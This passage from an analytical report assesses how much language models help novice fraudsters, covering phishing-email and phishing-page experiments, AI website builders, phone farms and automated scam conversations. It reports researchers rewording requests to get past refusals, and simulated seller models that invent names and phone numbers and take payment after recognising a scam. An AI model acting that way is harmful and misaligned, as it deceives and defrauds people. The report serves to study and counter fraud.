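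Czybik and colleagues say that emails tailored by a model have almost triple the click rate of generic emails. But the two kinds of email went to somewhat different people, as most of the generic ones went to employees about whom a web search found nothing. Among employees with some public information, the click rate for generic emails was between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent, depending on the group and the email. Tailoring therefore probably came closer to doubling the click rate among similar people.

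Employees with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a tailored email, apparently because the models paraphrased away most of the details. An expert would probably notice this, but a beginner might assume that more detail about a target is always better.

For someone working alone, the time saved may matter more than the click rate. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours and produced 24 clicks. The automated system emailed 3,310 people for about three cents each and produced 330 clicks. But the researchers also needed a list of addresses, plausible sender identities, a mail server and a model they had trained further for the job.

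The subject of a message also matters. In Francia and colleagues' test, the volunteers said they would click on 38 per cent of messages about their work, but only 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent of those about something they had posted online. This difference was larger and more reliable than the one between GPT-4 and the students, and a beginner could exploit it without a model.

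*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports another comparison, in which people rated model-written emails based on social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. The real emails are a useful baseline because offenders sent them. But emails probably reach such a database because somebody recognised them as phishing, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

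| Experiment | Clicks on model-written messages | Clicks on human-written messages | What it shows about beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% (experts); 12% (adapted spam) | Little, because experts built the tool |
| Heiding and Lermen | 11% of people; 4.5% of emails | No comparison | Only that the text can work |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 3.7% | 4.1% (template) | Little or no gain over a template |
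| Czybik and colleagues, tailored | 10.0% | 24.2% (expert) | Much higher volume; no novices took part |
| Francia and colleagues | 28% (intended clicks) | 21.3% (students) | A possible gain over novices without templates |

None of these experiments measured uplift as defined here, and none tracked what readers did after clicking a link. A reader who clicks won't necessarily enter a password or send money.

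### Writing in a language the offender doesn't know

Translation may give some beginners their largest gain at this stage, but none of these experiments tested it. Heiding and Lermen write that fraudsters can now easily overcome language barriers, though they worked only in English.

Language models should be compared with translation software, which was free and widely available long before ChatGPT. That software was often good enough for a short, fixed message such as a fake delivery notice, and a kit might already contain a version in the right language. A model is more useful when the text has to sound like a particular person. It can adjust the tone to suit a flirtatious message or a lawyer's letter, suggest expressions a local would use, and explain what a victim's reply implies. Workers in scam compounds already rely on such tools to write to people whose languages they don't speak,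 which suggests the translations are at least good enough to make money.

How much translation helps depends on which languages the beginner speaks. A British student who wants to defraud British pensioners doesn't need it, but somebody who speaks no English gains access to millions of potential victims in richer countries and may have no other way to talk to them. An average over all beginners would hide this difference, and an experiment with only native speakers could find almost no uplift even if models were helping many people elsewhere to start committing fraud.

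The same beginner can't check the result. Victims may forgive small errors, but other errors give the fraud away, as some operators of fake online shops have found.

### Pictures, voices and documents

For a false profile, a language model can write a life story and keep its details consistent. Copying a real person's profile is just as quick, but a suspicious victim might trace the photographs to that person online. An image generator avoids this by making a face that belongs to no real person. Image generators are a different kind of model from language models, but some chatbots now include one, so a beginner may not notice the difference.

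Offenders have started to use generated pictures. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a system for detecting phishing, describes emails collected at addresses set up to attract them. Two of the emails had their message inside a picture of a bank card that an AI model had probably made. Such examples show that the tools are in use but not how much they help, since a fraudster could also have copied a picture from the bank's website.

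Voice cloning needs separate software and a recording of the person to imitate. It lets beginners make a phone call that sounds like a victim's own relative, which most of them could not previously copy or buy cheaply. Someone or something still has to decide what the voice says during the call.

Fraudsters use forged documents to deceive both victims and banks. A picture of a passport may be enough to reassure a victim who already wants to believe in the person. Forged documents also feature in 30 per cent of false applications for bank accounts, as Mai and colleagues note, but a bank may check much more than how a document looks. A model that makes it easier to fool victims with documents may therefore do little to help a beginner get paid.

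### What offenders have done with generated text

Offenders now widely use generated text, at least for spam. Columbia Engineering reports that a 2025 study of malicious emails found that AI now writes more than half of spam. The lead author said that attackers mainly use it to correct spelling and grammar "rather than altering attack strategies". That would help people who write badly more than people who don't know what to write. However, much spam is only unwanted advertising, and the emails don't show whether a beginner or an experienced offender sent them.

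Fake online shops provided some of the earliest evidence from outside a laboratory. These sites copy product listings from real shops, take payment and usually send nothing. *Scam Sites at Scale*, a 2024 report by the security company Netcraft, recorded about 165 new web addresses a day with AI-generated content at the start of January and 450 a day at the end of July. Netcraft attributed the July spike to a single offender who was using language models to rewrite product descriptions for fake shops.

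This is good evidence that models make it easy to produce content in bulk, but poor evidence about beginners. One busy operation accounted for the spike, so we can infer almost nothing from the number of sites about how many people had entered the trade. The offender could also have left the copied descriptions as they were, and Netcraft does not report whether the new wording led more shoppers to pay.

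Later that year, Netcraft found fake shops whose listings still contained the chatbot's remarks about the request. It suggested that the operators either had too many listings to check or didn't know the language well enough to notice. If the second explanation is right, models were letting people run fake shops in a language they couldn't read well.

Newer counts are larger but no more informative about who is responsible. Netcraft said it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites imitating almost 200 brands in 2025 (McCarty Carino, 2026, *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*). That is an average of more than 500 sites per brand, which looks more like mass production than thousands of beginners making one site each. Netcraft's *Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift* reported only "early signs" of AI-generated text and images in fake shops. It also found sites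 with prices in local currencies and text in local languages, but offenders could have produced these with older tools.

### Could bad writing be an advantage?

Some fraudsters may not want a more convincing message. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why so many emails offering a share of a fortune still claimed to come from Nigeria, even though almost everyone had heard of the "Nigerian scam". He argued that an absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay.

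This helps because sending emails is cheap but answering replies isn't. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a statistics blog's account of the paper, explains that the largest cost is dealing with people who reply, some of whom drop out later without paying. Herley calls such people false positives, borrowing the term for a test that wrongly gives a positive result. A reply is worth answering only if

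p × G > C,

where p is the chance that the person will pay, G is the amount they would pay, and C is the cost of the conversation.

As an invented example, suppose each victim pays £1,000. A fluent email brings 500 replies, 10 of them from people who will eventually pay. A crude email sent to the same number of people loses 2 of these victims, and so £2,000, but it avoids nearly all of the 490 replies that would have wasted the fraudster's time.

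| Invented case | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit if a conversation costs £30 | Profit if a conversation costs 30p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent email | 500 | 10 | –£5,000 | £9,850 |
| Crude email | 50 | 8 | £6,500 | £7,985 |

If each conversation costs the fraudster £30, the fluent email loses money and the crude one makes a good profit. At 30p, the fluent email is more profitable, because the fraudster can afford to talk to hundreds of people who will never pay. The two are equally profitable at about £4.44. So if a model can hold the conversations almost for free, Herley's argument weakens and good writing becomes more valuable.

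Screening would still be somewhat useful. Sceptical people can report a scam as well as waste the beginner's time, and a beginner might lose their only account after a single report. Attracting 10 victims instead of 8 also has little point if the beginner can cash out only 2 thefts.

The argument also doesn't apply to every fraud. In ordinary phishing, a more convincing message has little downside, because the victim types a password into a fake page and the sender doesn't have to spend time on a conversation. For *PiMRef*, researchers replied to phishing emails while posing as cautious recipients, and the senders rarely answered.

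Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. A simpler explanation for the crude ones may be that newcomers send most of them and nearly always fail, while a few better-written scams make most of the money. In that case, bad writing is a weakness that a model would fix.

If Herley is right, a model could make things worse for a beginner who talks to victims personally. An old, absurd story screens out sceptics, even if the beginner who copies it doesn't realise this. A more believable version from a model would lose that advantage and fill the beginner's inbox with people who never pay. Herley also shows that learning to pick out likely victims takes experience with many of them, which beginners don't have.

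### An experiment on beginners' own messages

Comparing how often beginners' own messages succeed with and without a model would answer this question. The volunteer trial proposed above could do this if everyone had translation software as well as kits, and if the researchers tested every message participants produced. That includes the kind of hopeless message that Francia and colleagues removed, because preventing those may be most of the benefit.

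Half the participants should write in their own language and half in one they don't speak. If models mainly help with language, the gain should be large in the second group and close to zero in the first. A gain in both would suggest that models also help beginners choose a story and persuade people. Some participants should write generic messages and others tailored ones, all within a fixed time, and researchers should count usable messages as well as clicks.

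If 4 per cent of recipients click on beginners' unaided messages and a model raises that to 8 per cent, the experiment would need about 550 recipients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That figure holds only if every message has a different author. If ten volunteers wrote all the messages for a group of 550, the result would depend mostly on how good those ten happened to be.

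To test Herley's argument, the researchers would have to let recipients reply, not just count clicks. They would also have to record how much of the writer's time each conversation took, including those that ended without a payment.

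## Websites, accounts and other technical setup: does generated code replace bought kits?

Most frauds need some technology behind the message. A phishing email has to lead to a page that collects passwords, and a fake investment needs a website or app where victims can watch their supposed profits grow. The offender also needs accounts and phone numbers to contact people. All of this has to stay online long enough to make money, although platforms close accounts and hosting companies remove sites.

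Technical setup therefore involves getting a site or account to work once, then replacing each one that somebody shuts down for as long as the fraud lasts. Generated code helps mainly with the first task.

### What a beginner can buy without a model

One worker interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said a copied investment site cost a little over $200, including laptop, tablet and mobile versions and the source code. Buyers could find it by searching an ordinary shopping site. This is one person's second-hand account, but researchers who looked at sellers directly found similar prices. *Scaling the Fraud Economy* (Le Touz and Wòjcik, 2026) describes dozens of sellers of software for romance-baiting and related scams. The security company DigiCert (2026) reports the price of one widely used phishing kit.

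| What is for sale | Approximate price | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Old or stolen social media account | From $0.10 | Le Touz and Wòjcik |
| Scam website template with hosting | From $50 | Le Touz and Wòjcik |
| Identity for setting up a false profile | $70 to $100 | Gressel and colleagues |
| Replica investment platform with source code | A little over $200 | Gressel and colleagues |
| Phishing kit | $500 | DigiCert |
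| Full package: website, app, hosting, trading software and a registered company | From $2,500 | Le Touz and Wòjcik |

Le Touz and Wòjcik bought access to one platform also used by a group that stole more than $13 million. Setting it up took several steps, such as connecting an email provider, but it offered ready-made templates in many languages.

At these prices, a model can save a beginner a few hundred dollars on a basic site. That matters to somebody with no money, but the money taken from a single victim could cover the cost of a bought site many times over. The model also saves little time, since the bought site already works.

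A model may be more useful for avoiding kit sellers. Buying from a public advertisement doesn't require an introduction, but the seller can take the money and deliver nothing, or disappear later. One of the two software suppliers that Di Girolamo studied closed in December 2025, saying hackers had compromised its servers. Its customers had relied on it for 13 products. A model can also imitate the website of a small local bank that no kit covers.

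### Generated pages against real kits

*PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between generated code and kits. The researchers had 14 models imitate the login pages of four well-known companies, which produced about 28,000 pages that displayed properly. They then entered invented login details to see whether each page stored them. They never edited the code by hand, because they wanted to represent an offender with little programming knowledge.

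Only 38.7 per cent of the generated pages worked, compared with 57.8 per cent of 64 real kits. But three of the commercial models did better than the kits, with success rates of 70.9 to 89.7 per cent.

The reported success rate for the kits is probably too low. The researchers couldn't test thirteen kits, which had no destination filled in for the stolen data, but still counted them in the total. Without those, 37 of 51 kits (72.5 per cent) worked, and only two models did better.

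The most common fault in the generated pages was that they seemed to accept the details but saved nothing. A beginner who never tested the page might not find out why the fraud was failing. But testing takes no programming skill, and a beginner can throw away a bad page and ask for another. If each attempt had an independent 38.7 per cent chance of working, five attempts would produce at least one working page 91 per cent of the time. The same model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower for weak models. The best model would need only about two attempts, and even the most expensive model cost less than a dollar per page.

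The pages looked less impressive. Sixty-one people compared a sample of them with the real sites and rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average. This was a harsh test, because victims don't see the real page alongside the fake one. Ji and colleagues report no similarity ratings for the kits.

The models answered about 97 per cent of requests, after the researchers had reworded many of them. Uncensored models answered almost everything, but usually no more than 45 per cent of their pages worked. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models' poor coding holds offenders back more than refusals do.

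The AI Security Institute reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fraud advice, but the two results are compatible. A request for a login page looks like ordinary web design, so models are less likely to refuse it than a request for help deceiving a victim, which is more obviously harmful. The uncensored models that Ji and colleagues used were also small, and a larger one might code much better.

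OpenAI's GPT-5 was an exception. It refused more often than the other models, and only about a third of its pages worked. Many of the failed pages sent visitors on to the real site without saving anything. Ji and colleagues think this may be a safeguard but don't claim to know.

No beginners took part in this experiment. When the first results were poor, two researchers examined them and improved the instructions, which a beginner might not know how to do.

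### Site builders, and kits with AI inside

AI website builders turn a written description into a finished site and often host it too. Security companies have been warning about them since 2025. The strongest warning is in Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026), which says criminals "no longer need design or coding skills" to make a convincing fake. Malwarebytes published it after finding a copy of its own site.

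Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* provides better evidence, because its researchers tried an AI website builder themselves. In 2025 they made fully working phishing sites with one or two prompts, without any refusals. Proofpoint also detected tens of thousands of malicious links to sites on that builder every month.

However, many of these sites handled only part of the fraud. In several campaigns, offenders used generated code alongside bought kits, with the generated page sending visitors on to a fake login page run by the kit. One offender's imitation of a delivery company's site had in effect become a new kit, because it was made on a free account and anyone could therefore copy it and rebrand it with a prompt.

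Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the phishing pages it found on AI website builders in spring 2025 "relatively rudimentary". A year later, DeHarty (2026) reported in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* that a few prompts produced pages that looked and worked much like the real ones. Different companies collected these examples, so they don't measure progress precisely, but the builders seem to have improved.

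Kit sellers have adopted AI too. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports on a type of phishing that abuses the codes people use to sign in on a new device. The security company Huntress saw 1,380 per cent more of it in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, and linked much of it to subscription services that combine kits with AI tools. Across hundreds of incidents, Huntress found no two identical messages.

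A percentage that large often means the starting number was small, and the subscriptions offer much more than AI. Still, a beginner who subscribes can benefit from a model without knowing how to use one.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) make a broader claim about skill in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

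The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues argue that what separates the most dangerous users from the rest is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", by which they mean building a system around a model so that it can carry out many steps of an attack by itself.

Their main evidence is that a user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of its variation. They also saw more users with low or moderate skill asking for help during live break-ins, whereas earlier such users had mostly wanted help preparing.

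The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The score includes the model's contribution, so a novice can score highly by depending on the model for everything. The score also measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

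Orchestration may also be a separate skill. The main example is a spying campaign whose operators connected Claude to a set of hacking tools and broke into government systems in several countries. Beginners would benefit if somebody packaged such a system, but few of them could build one today.

These findings concern hacking, and only some of them are likely to apply to fraud. The most common use was writing malicious software, which 67 per cent of the users did. A model that can do this can presumably also write the code for a fake online shop. Carrying out many steps without human help is less useful when the next step depends on a victim's reply. It might help more with routine work such as replacing sites that have been shut down, but the study didn't examine this.

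### Phone farms

A phone farm is a collection of phones that one person controls from a single computer, letting them run many accounts that each seem to belong to an ordinary user. In *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, a July 2026 report, Elizen, Santos and Sell argue that AI has made these farms much easier to run. They work for Human Security, which sells software that detects this kind of activity and so has an interest in the threat seeming large.

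Elizen and colleagues bought a phone farm and took it apart. Operating one requires scripts that tell each phone what to tap and type, and an AI assistant can now write and test these from a plain description. They say the assistant doesn't run the farm by itself. They did not watch a novice use one, so their claim about skill is an inference from the product's features.

They also estimated what a farm would cost someone who wanted to rent everything. The report's headline figure is $2,790 a month, but the items in its table add up to $2,970.

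| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rented virtual phones | $1,200 |
| Automated engagement with targets | $600 |
| General AI use | $500 |
| People to chat with targets | $480 |
| Internet addresses, a phone number and account management | $150 |
| AI-generated content | $40 |

The two items explicitly for AI cost $540, or 18 per cent of the total, though the automated engagement may also use AI. Even this low-effort version includes money for human chatters. It leaves out a fake investment site and any way of moving stolen money, so a beginner who bought all of it could contact many people but would still not have everything the fraud needs.

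### Keeping it running

A model can write a profile, but it can't issue a working phone number or a web address, so offenders still have to buy these. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted more than 1.5 million domain names (web addresses such as example.com) in a year of phishing attacks. Criminals had registered 77 per cent of them for phishing. Phone numbers have large suppliers too. Milburn (2026) reports on an investigation that found 94 sites in 17 countries, all using one company's software to manage banks of SIM cards.

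Large groups prepare for some of their websites to be removed, while a beginner with only one has no backup. The security company Silent Push (2026) reports that one big scam network divides its sites among several hosting arrangements so that investigators can't remove them all at once. In June 2026, Infoblox, the company where Le Touz and Wòjcik work, reported 236,493 domains with investment scams built from related templates. At the peak, about 15,000 new ones appeared each month, and there were signs that one operator controlled a large share.

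AI website builders make setup easier in one respect, because many include free hosting. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) found that phishing on free hosting accounts had increased again after a fall. They list the hosts' own AI tools among the features that attract phishers, and note that hosts struggle to remove harmful pages in time.

But a company that both builds and hosts a site can also stop it while it is being built or after it is published. After Proofpoint reported its findings, the builder removed a cluster of hundreds of phishing domains within a week, so a beginner who relies on one builder could lose every site at once. The builder had also begun checking prompts as users typed them and scanning published sites every day.

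How much generated code helps depends on the fraud. A phishing page may need to survive only a few hours, and a model can quickly make another for the next batch of emails. An investment scam can take weeks, and a victim who has already deposited money will probably become suspicious if the platform disappears, and a quickly made copy won't restore their trust.

### Can beginners repair what they can't read?

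Forum members warned Hughes and colleagues that people who don't understand code can't fix it when it breaks. The silent failures that Ji and colleagues found are a good example, although the models they tested wrote each page in one attempt, without running it.

Coding agents can run a program, see what went wrong and try again, so they could probably catch many of these faults. Among the banned accounts, 80 per cent of users had already misused Anthropic's coding agent. The follow-up to the hacking trial, described earlier, shows how capable such agents had become by April 2026.

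The argument that beginners can't repair code is probably out of date for a simple fraud site, though it still has some force for problems outside the code. An agent can test whether a form saves a password, but it may not be able to find out why a host closed an account or why visitors left without paying. A beginner also has to know what to ask for, whereas a kit that experienced offenders have refined already includes details a newcomer might not think of, such as letting victims withdraw a small sum.

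Agents remove most of the difficulty of building a site, but cheap kits had already removed much of it. Beyond that, agents probably help most when people can't find a seller they trust or want a site that nobody sells.

### Prices, samples and a longer trial

Kit prices would help test whether beginners are replacing bought kits with generated code. If they are, sales of simple templates should fall, and sellers should turn to things a model can't provide, such as hosting and phone numbers. Researchers would need to track the number of sales as well as prices, because sellers can also use models to make kits more cheaply, which would lower prices but increase sales.

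Existing counts don't show what share of fraud sites are generated and what share are copied. Infoblox searched for sites with shared templates, so it would miss one-off generated sites, while Netcraft's figure of 100,000 covers only AI-generated ones. Researchers could estimate the shares by taking a random sample of all reported fraud sites and classifying each as copied, generated or mixed. Ji and colleagues found styling patterns in generated pages that might help, though mixed sites would be hard to classify.

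The sample should also record who runs each site, as far as hosting and payment records allow, to separate newcomers from large operations.

The volunteer trial proposed earlier could test how well participants keep a site running if it lasted two weeks instead of an afternoon. Everyone would get a kit and a small budget for invented domains and accounts, and half would also get a coding agent. Staff playing the hosting companies would remove sites whenever they detected them. The researchers would record how many hours each participant's site stayed online and how much of the budget was left.

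## Talking to victims: can a model keep up the deception for a beginner?

Once a website and an account are working, somebody has to talk to the victims. This stage has four parts: making first contact, building trust, asking for money, and dealing with doubt, which can come up at any point.

### First contact

Most experiments begin after first contact, so there is little experimental evidence on that stage. The volunteers in the romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. In Squire's simulated marketplace, the buyer always wrote first. Real strangers can ignore a message, and presumably most do.

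The first message is often very simple. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model poses as a potential victim so that researchers can study scammers. One scammer opened by saying that the supposed victim's posts were interesting, which a beginner could write without a model.

The scammer must next decide which targets are worth more time. Workers in scam compounds have to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and then their team decides whether to continue. A model can collect the same facts, but a beginner has no team to judge them. Herley's argument implies that this decision matters less if talking takes almost no time or money.

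### Seven days with a disguised model

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building part directly. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one of them was a model. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

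Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished, and they trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007; a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). The model did particularly well on emotional trust and sense of connection, but its lead on reliability was small enough to be due to chance. Participants sent the model 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

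The model persuaded ten of the 22 participants (46 per cent) to install its app, compared with four (18 per cent) for the human partners. Each participant received both requests, so the difference passes the usual 5 per cent significance test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity app, so some participants may have found the productivity app more useful.

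The human partners had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they would probably have done better. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a model can replace an experienced scammer. It is more informative about beginners, since somebody with a playbook and six hours of training is quite similar to a beginner with a good kit. But nobody in the experiment used a model to help them chat, so it doesn't measure how much a model would help a beginner.

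A beginner would also need software to manage the chatbot's conversations. Without it, the models answered instantly and at length, never wrote first and did not recognise when a new day had begun. The researchers built software to pace the replies, make them more casual, summarise earlier days and restart conversations that had gone quiet. The agent still forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again. Participants accepted ordinary excuses for such mistakes.

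Someone who copies messages to and from a chatbot can supply the pauses and remember the victim's name without special software, but this takes up much of the time a model is supposed to save. The beginner could also buy a scam bot or have a coding agent build one, so the software is probably a smaller obstacle now than at the time of the experiment.

Spokoyny and colleagues ran into similar problems in longer conversations with scammers, one of which lasted 28 days. Early versions of their system said good morning in the evening and tried to send pictures on platforms where it couldn't. People approved every selfie and every move to another messaging service. *Anansi* (2026), which describes a similar system for studying job scams, also has a person step in when the model's replies might seem artificial.

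These projects needed supervision, but a criminal might not, because researchers have ethical duties that criminals ignore. On the other hand, playing the victim is easier than playing the scammer, because a scammer wants to believe that the person replying has money, and the supposed victim can be vague or forgetful and doesn't have to persuade anyone.

Seven days is also short for a romance scam. Gressel and colleagues kept the experiment brief to avoid hurting people who became attached to their partners, so it can't show whether a model could keep its story consistent for three months or whether a victim would remain interested.

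### Asking for money

Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. A study of charitable giving comes a little closer to fraud, because the participants gave up real money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or a chatbot that discussed something neutral.

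The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years. They raised the average donation by about 7p compared with the neutral conversation, and the model raised it by about 21p. This is good evidence that a model can persuade strangers to give small sums at least as well as trained people can. But giving a well-known charity part of an unexpected pound is very different from sending £20,000 to someone you have never met.

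About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect any influence from the model or the fundraisers. This loss of influence would hardly matter in a fraud that needs only one payment, but it could matter in an investment scam, where the offender wants the victim to keep depositing money. However, the offender in such a scam would keep talking to the victim between deposits.

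The same researchers ran larger experiments on political opinions, which suggest that models are less persuasive when they have to pass as human. Models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, mostly because they could supply far more information. A typical reply from a model had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

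A fraudster's model has to work within roughly these limits if it is pretending to be a person. Even so, a tie with champion debaters would be an excellent result for a beginner. Untrained members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and an indirect comparison across two of the experiments suggests that the slowed-down model moved them by roughly twice as much. Winning an argument about policy differs from winning someone's affection, but the result suggests that a disguised model could still be much more persuasive than most beginners.

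### The free patio furniture

Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, tested language models on a complete conversation from a common small fraud. The seller advertises free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In November 2026, ten current models each played the seller in 120 simulated conversations. Of these 1,200, 737 (61 per cent) ended with the buyer paying at least part of the fee in advance, usually by the third exchange.

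The buyers were also models, and Squire gave them four different personalities. The table includes only conversations in which the seller neither refused to take part nor warned the buyer.

| Simulated buyer | What the buyer needed before paying | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | A delivery date and terms that didn't keep changing | 87% |
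| Cautious | Some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | A sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again | 21% |

The overall figure of 61 per cent depends on this mix of personalities. Each of the four accounted for a quarter of the conversations, and three were fairly easy to satisfy. If every buyer had been guarded, only 17 per cent of conversations would have ended in payment. Nobody knows what mix a real seller would meet, so neither percentage can be used to predict how many people would pay.

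In each conversation, the same model played both buyer and seller, so a high score could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Squire also told the buyers that they were in a simulation, that they wanted the furniture and that they would pay for delivery under the right conditions. A real buyer may lose interest, find another listing or ask a friend whether the offer sounds suspicious.

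The models behaved differently as sellers. xAI's Grok refused all 120 conversations. Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the conversation but agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which protects the buyer as effectively as a refusal. Two other models took money from most of the easier buyers but offered payment on delivery to nearly all the guarded ones.

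Three models invented names or telephone numbers when buyers were guarded, and these models received 46 of the 50 payments that guarded buyers made. Models acting as sellers identified the arrangement as a possible scam in 472 conversations, but still took the money in 133 of them. One reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, which didn't exist.

If one of these models refuses, a beginner could try another. But to complete the fraud, the beginner would also need a listing, a marketplace account and a payment account, which Squire left out. The beginner could lose any of these after the first complaint.

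### Doubt rises when money comes up

*SCRIPTMIND*, a study by researchers from Korean universities and the Korean National Police Agency, measured how suspicion changes during a fraudulent phone call. Ninety people listened to a recorded script in which a caller pretended to be from a prosecutor's office, and rated their suspicion from 1 to 7 after each of five stages. Some listeners received warnings during the call, so the ratings from those who received none are a better guide to how an unprotected person might react.

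| Stage of the call | Average suspicion, all listeners | Average suspicion, listeners without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The caller introduces a false criminal case | 5.37 | 5.07 |
| The caller links the listener to the case | 5.06 | 4.80 |
| The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.21 | 4.13 |
| The caller asks for financial information | 5.83 | 5.23 |
| The caller says a summons will follow | 5.27 | 4.43 |

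Listeners grew less suspicious while the caller explained official-sounding procedures, then much more suspicious when the caller asked about their bank accounts. Among those who hadn't been warned, suspicion fell again afterwards. A caller who gets past the question about money may therefore face less resistance for a while.

The absolute suspicion scores are probably too high, because the researchers told listeners that the caller might be a fraudster. Listeners also couldn't hang up or challenge the caller. The changes between stages are more useful, but they come from a single script that frightens people with a criminal investigation. Suspicion might develop differently over weeks of friendly messages, especially if the victim is the first to ask about investing.

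If the same pattern holds in other frauds, beginners need the most help when asking for money. Prepared scripts help less here because victims object in different ways. A model can generate immediate, calm replies, without the nervousness that might give a beginner away. It can also invent details to satisfy the victim, as the most willing sellers did in Squire's experiment.

People aren't very good at noticing such inventions. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Those claims were about policies, though, whereas a victim can check some lies about a person fairly easily. Calling an invented phone number or asking for a live video call may expose the fraud, however well the model writes.

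### Doing the talking and giving advice

These results look much worse than those of the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models rarely gave fraudsters material they could use immediately. This is mainly because the two kinds of test give a model different tasks. In the Institute's test, Mai and colleagues used the model as an adviser, and only two of the 12 questions in each conversation were about contacting and deceiving the victim.

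In Squire's experiment, the model played the seller. Most of its messages were ones an honest seller might write, about details such as when the furniture could arrive and where to send the fee. Unlike a request for advice on deceiving people, a friendly message about a delivery usually gives a model no obvious reason to refuse, because what makes the sale fraudulent happens afterwards.

Romance scams can look even more innocent. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three companies' filters could detect invented scam conversations. One filter flagged almost 98 per cent of tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. It flagged only 2 per cent of romance-baiting conversations, and the researchers judged that it flagged even these for the wrong reasons. The romance-baiting conversations covered only first contact and trust-building, so they contained little except friendly chat.

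The tests also measured success differently. The Institute graded each answer on how useful it would be to an offender, whereas Squire counted payments from simulated buyers who already wanted the furniture. A model could easily do badly on the first measure and well on the second, so the difference between the Institute's 5.6 per cent useful help and Squire's 61 per cent successful frauds doesn't show how much models improved.

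Newer models may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used in both studies. When the Institute tested it as an adviser, it was among the guarded models that rarely gave more than general information. Yet it also wrote most of the messages in the seven-day experiment, where it won more trust as a conversation partner than people with six hours of training did.

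A beginner may not need to learn how to deceive someone if a model can do the talking. They still have to give the model a role, connect it to victims and decide when it should ask for money. Tests that only measure a model's advice will miss much of the help it could give at this stage.

### What an automated conversation costs

Running both sides of Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. A fraudster would pay only for the seller's side. With the four cheapest models, the cost per payment was below half a cent even counting both sides.

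Real buyers would refuse much more often, but the seller could still profit despite many refusals. Under Herley's rule for which replies are worth answering, at 1.5 cents per conversation and $70 per theft, one payment in about 4,700 conversations would cover the cost of the model. The accounts would probably cost more than the model. If, hypothetically, a platform closed a $5 account after every 20 conversations, accounts would add 25 cents per conversation.

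These figures seem to contradict what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for automated conversations. This is probably partly because the interviews took place in late 2024 and 2025, and models of the same ability have become cheaper since then. Romance scams can also involve hundreds or thousands of messages, whereas Squire's buyers usually paid after about six in total.

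At Squire's average of roughly a quarter of a cent per message, 50 replies a day for 30 days would cost $3.75. Replies usually cost more in a long conversation, because the model has to process the earlier messages too. If each reply cost ten times as much, the total would be $37.50. If, again using invented numbers, a compound spent $300 a month on a captive worker who handled 50 conversations, its labour cost would be $6 per conversation. Either the model or the worker could therefore be cheaper.

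A beginner instead has to compare the model's price with the value of their own time. Writing the same 1,500 replies themselves would take 25 hours at one minute each. Even at the higher estimate of $37.50, the model costs $1.50 per hour saved.

### Does the final request still need a skilled person?

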